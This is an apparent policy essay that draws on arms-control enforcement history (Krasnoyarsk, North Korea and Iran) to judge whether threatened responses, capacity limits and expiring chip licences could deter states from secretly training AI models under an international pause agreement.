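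In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. American negotiators had thought such a violation very unlikely because a radar of that kind is almost impossible to hide. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet leaders built it anyway because they expected a response they could accept.

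The type of response matters as well as its likelihood. Iklé called a response "restorative" if it only returns the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement. A state that expects only this response can gain by cheating without risking a loss if it is caught. Suppose discovery leaves the invented state with 50, the value of complying, instead of a loss of 100. Even if others always respond, the chance of detection would have to be 99% to deter it.

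Being caught deters a government more if the response is punitive, such as an arms build-up that leaves the violator weaker than it was before the violation. But the injured country has to pay for that response and accept a more dangerous rivalry. Iklé expected some governments to overlook a violation rather than put other policies at risk.

### Why a state can refuse what a company cannot

A prosecutor who catches a company breaking the law can open a case without asking another government. Courts can seize documents, freeze accounts and imprison executives, and customers can leave before any verdict. After Volkswagen's emissions fraud was exposed, American courts sent two of its employees to prison. A company can appeal and lobby, but it can't expel the investigators, and it can escape a country's law only by giving up its business there.

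A government caught in a violation can deny it, declare the site a military secret, expel the inspectors or leave the agreement. Other governments then have to agree on the evidence, choose a response and accept its drawbacks. Roberts observes that some find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Governments far from the danger may take little interest. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's weapons. More governments would probably respond to a hidden AI run if they saw the model as a danger to everyone than if they saw it as a military advantage over one rival.

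### North Korea's violation and the late response

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept the treaty's required inspections until 1992. That May it declared 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. By September, about four months later, inspectors had reported that their measurements did not match the declaration. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the mismatch pointed to undeclared plutonium.

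North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA formally found it in violation. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded fuel from a reactor, which stopped inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had been used.

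The United States could find no punishment that was both effective and acceptable. It had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off, and Koch and colleagues report that a military strike risked hundreds of thousands of casualties. So after being caught, North Korea was offered aid instead. Under a deal in October 1994, it would get fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium plants. The United States, Japan and South Korea had spent about $2.4 billion on the deal by the end of 2005, but the reactors were never finished.

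The deal kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, gave sanctions much of the credit for North Korea's decision, according to Roberts. But North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted this, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

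The Security Council did not impose sanctions until July 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA's finding, and then in response to missile launches. Stronger sanctions followed, but North Korea had tested six nuclear weapons by September 2017. Koch and colleagues argue that the leadership could tolerate sanctions because ordinary people bore most of the hardship and China, which accounted for over 90% of the country's trade, kept trading with it. The United States also repeatedly eased the pressure in order to restart talks, for example by releasing $25 million of frozen North Korean funds in 2007. In the decision rule, L was small for the leaders making the decision.

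### Iran's programme and its cost

Iran is a better test of whether severe consequences stop a state, because it eventually faced them. In August 2002 an exile group revealed a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then learned that Iran had been working on enrichment since the mid-1980s, so the programme had stayed hidden for about 17 years. In September 2009 American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow for about three years.

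UN sanctions on Iran began in December 2006, but the harshest limits on oil sales and banking came only between 2010 and 2012. Fortune (2015) describes the results for Iranian firms as unstable growth, high inflation and a shortage of hard currency. Koch and colleagues believe that Iran negotiated largely because its society could not tolerate the sanctions. In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief.

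Estimates of the total cost of Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. Sadjadpour's *What Might Happen After Iran Sanctions Are Lifted* (2014) put it at about $100 billion in lost investment, lost oil revenue and sanctions. Gulf News' *Iran lost $500 billion in its nuclear programme* attributes the $500 billion figure to a conference organiser in Dubai. *Will Iranians Finally Get Rid of the Nuclear Burden?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to Iran's government, claims $1.5 trillion in lost trade since 2012. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the $30 billion assumed earlier for a hidden training run at k = 10.

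These costs changed Iran's policy without ending the programme. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in late 2003, mainly because of exposure and international pressure. This is the best evidence in either case that being caught can deter a government from part of what it wants to do. But Iran kept enriching uranium. After the United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran gained much less by complying, and a year later it began to exceed the agreed limits. The last figure inspectors could establish, for 13 June 2025, was an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

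On that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. A wider war began in February 2026, and fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, estimated in April that this war had already cost Iran $144 billion (range $50 billion to $299 billion), or 40% of its pre-war yearly output.

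The attacks reduced both what Iran could make and what other governments knew about its nuclear programme. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. The day before the bombing started, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, which is weapons grade, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

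### Delays longer than the response window

The next table compares the date on which each violation became known with the date of the next UN sanctions on that country.

| Violation | Became known | Next UN sanctions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | September 1992 | July 2006 | almost 14 years |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment | October 2002 | July 2006 | almost 4 years |
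| Iran's plant at Natanz | August 2002 | December 2006 | over 4 years |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | September 2009 | June 2010 | 9 months |

The response window in Gan's model is 12 months at the start of a pause and less than six months after two years. Of these four responses, only the one to Fordow would have come in time, and only early in the pause. In that case, the Security Council already had a sanctions system for Iran and only had to tighten it. This supports Koch and colleagues' recommendation that governments decide in advance, as far as they can, how they would respond to the most likely violations.

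Both countries are known because they violated the rules, so their cases cannot show how many governments complied for fear of being caught. Koch and colleagues accept that their sample is skewed in this way, but they offer an explanation that applies beyond the two countries. In three of their four cases, the violator generally had more at stake in cheating than the enforcers had in stopping it. An AI agreement might be different, because a secret model could threaten the enforcing country as much as it benefits the violator.

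### Responses proposed for AI agreements

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, members could use other means to disrupt or slow a forbidden project. The draft also restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to countries that have not joined. A coalition with most of the world's chips and much of its trade could use these measures to put heavy pressure on a small state.

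The United States and China are harder to punish. They would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so if one cheated, the other would have to lead the response against a nuclear-armed trading partner. One advantage of a dispute between two countries is that no other party can weaken the demand for compliance. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle its radar at Krasnoyarsk. That dispute was the only purely bilateral case that Koch and colleagues studied, and the only one that ended peacefully in compliance.

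Resuming AI development is the quickest response, since the injured country needs nobody's permission. It is close to the kind of response Iklé called restorative. The threat of resuming deters violations in Gan's model because both countries value an open race much less than the pause. A government that expected to win the race would fear it less. The threat is also hard to believe from a government that shares Scher and colleagues' view that premature superintelligence could cause human extinction, because carrying it out would endanger that government's own people.

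Cutting off chips works slowly against an evader that already has them. Chips can last for years, so an embargo would do little to stop a training run due to finish in six months. Sabotage or bombing could stop it sooner, if the attacker knew where the chips were. But a finished model fits on a few hard drives, which can be copied and are far easier to move than 440.9 kilograms of uranium. An attack after training ended might destroy the data centre but not the model, and it would probably end inspections too.

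### Whether the fear of attack would be enough

One reader of Plan A doubts that the United States or China would attempt a hidden project in a world where the leading powers fear AI so much that they have dismantled their own chip supply. The reader thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering such a project, that bombing would very likely follow, and that both governments would know this in advance.

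The argument depends more on the threat of bombing than on the chance of discovery. With a 70% chance of discovery, the hypothetical state complies only if it expects at least a 71% chance of a response if discovered. North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon in 1994, but it avoided an attack largely because it could inflict terrible losses on South Korea. China and the United States could each destroy the other's cities. They are also the only two states that could hide many chips, so a threat to bomb a hidden data centre is less believable against them than against any other state. The threat could still have some effect on them, since a limited strike or covert sabotage need not lead to nuclear war, but a leader considering a hidden run could reasonably put the chance of such a response well below 71%.

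Another reader objected that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat. Frightened governments might agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from cheating.

### Evidence that leaders explain away

A critic of Plan A accepts that deliberate cheating is not worthwhile under the plan's incentives but doubts that leaders will read the evidence honestly. An official has to decide whether a discrepancy in a chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a hidden project, and that official's government may not want a crisis. The critic notes that in several of the disasters Plan A describes, monitoring works but the people in charge find reasons to ignore it.

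The North Korean case partly supports this. After the admission of October 2002, many officials still believed that the enrichment programme was rudimentary. They changed their minds in 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. The earlier evidence was ambiguous, so some of the delay was honest error. Leaders can also see a violation where there is none, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

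The critic proposes a code of conduct that would commit leaders to telling the truth and admitting mistakes. It would have little force against a leader who gains by ignoring the evidence. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a violation would probably help more, because a government would then have to break a specific promise to ignore one.

### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that would monitor how the chip is used. When discussing how to protect this system, the paper assumes that retaliation can deter any detectable attack, which is the assumption Iklé questioned. But it also considers agreements in which the processors apply a shared set of rules, with updates that expire after a limited time.

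An operating licence could work in the same way. The chip would run only until a certain date, then need a new licence signed by the other parties. If all of them had to sign, any one could stop a violator's declared chips by refusing, whereas ordinary enforcement requires several governments to agree to act. China's reluctance to punish North Korea delayed sanctions, but a single reluctant government could not renew a licence by itself. With monthly licences, the chips would stop within a month of a refusal to sign.

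If this raised the chance of a response from 50% to 90%, and the loss stayed the same, the detection probability needed to deter the invented state would fall from 99% to 55%. Someone would still have to decide not to sign, so the response would not be fully automatic. Refusal would also hurt any hospitals and businesses that may depend on the same chips. A false alarm could be very expensive.

A licence has no direct effect on hidden chips that were made before the system existed, made secretly without the processor, or altered to bypass it. It deters a state by putting its declared chips at risk, which in Plan A's estimates greatly outnumber the hidden ones. That risk may also lead states to refuse to join. The paper warns that one bloc might exploit flaws in a licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. A government that feared this would want a reserve of unlicensed chips, which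 could later be used to train a forbidden model.

### When limits on capacity matter more than detection

Governments that doubt they would punish each other can still reduce what a hidden programme could build. The table shows how far this lowers the detection probability needed to deter the invented state at k = 1, for different values of the hidden model.

| Value of the hidden model (V) | Response certain | Response 50% likely | Response 25% likely |
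|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 99% | no probability is enough |
| 100 | 25% | 49% | 98% |
| 75 | 14% | 27% | 55% |
| 50 | none needed | none needed | none needed |

With a 50% chance of a response, raising the chance of detection from 60% to 90% would not deter a state that valued the model at 200. Halving that value to 100 would deter it, even with a 60% chance of detection. A compute penalty can help lower the value if the smaller model is worth much less to the state, but tracking chips before anyone can hide them would probably lower it more.

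Limits on capacity also need political will, but governments can impose them before there is a violation to argue about. They can still fail if someone supplies the state anyway. North Korea's enrichment programme probably advanced as far as it did because the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped it. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer producers, so a state that lost its legal supply would have more trouble finding another supplier.
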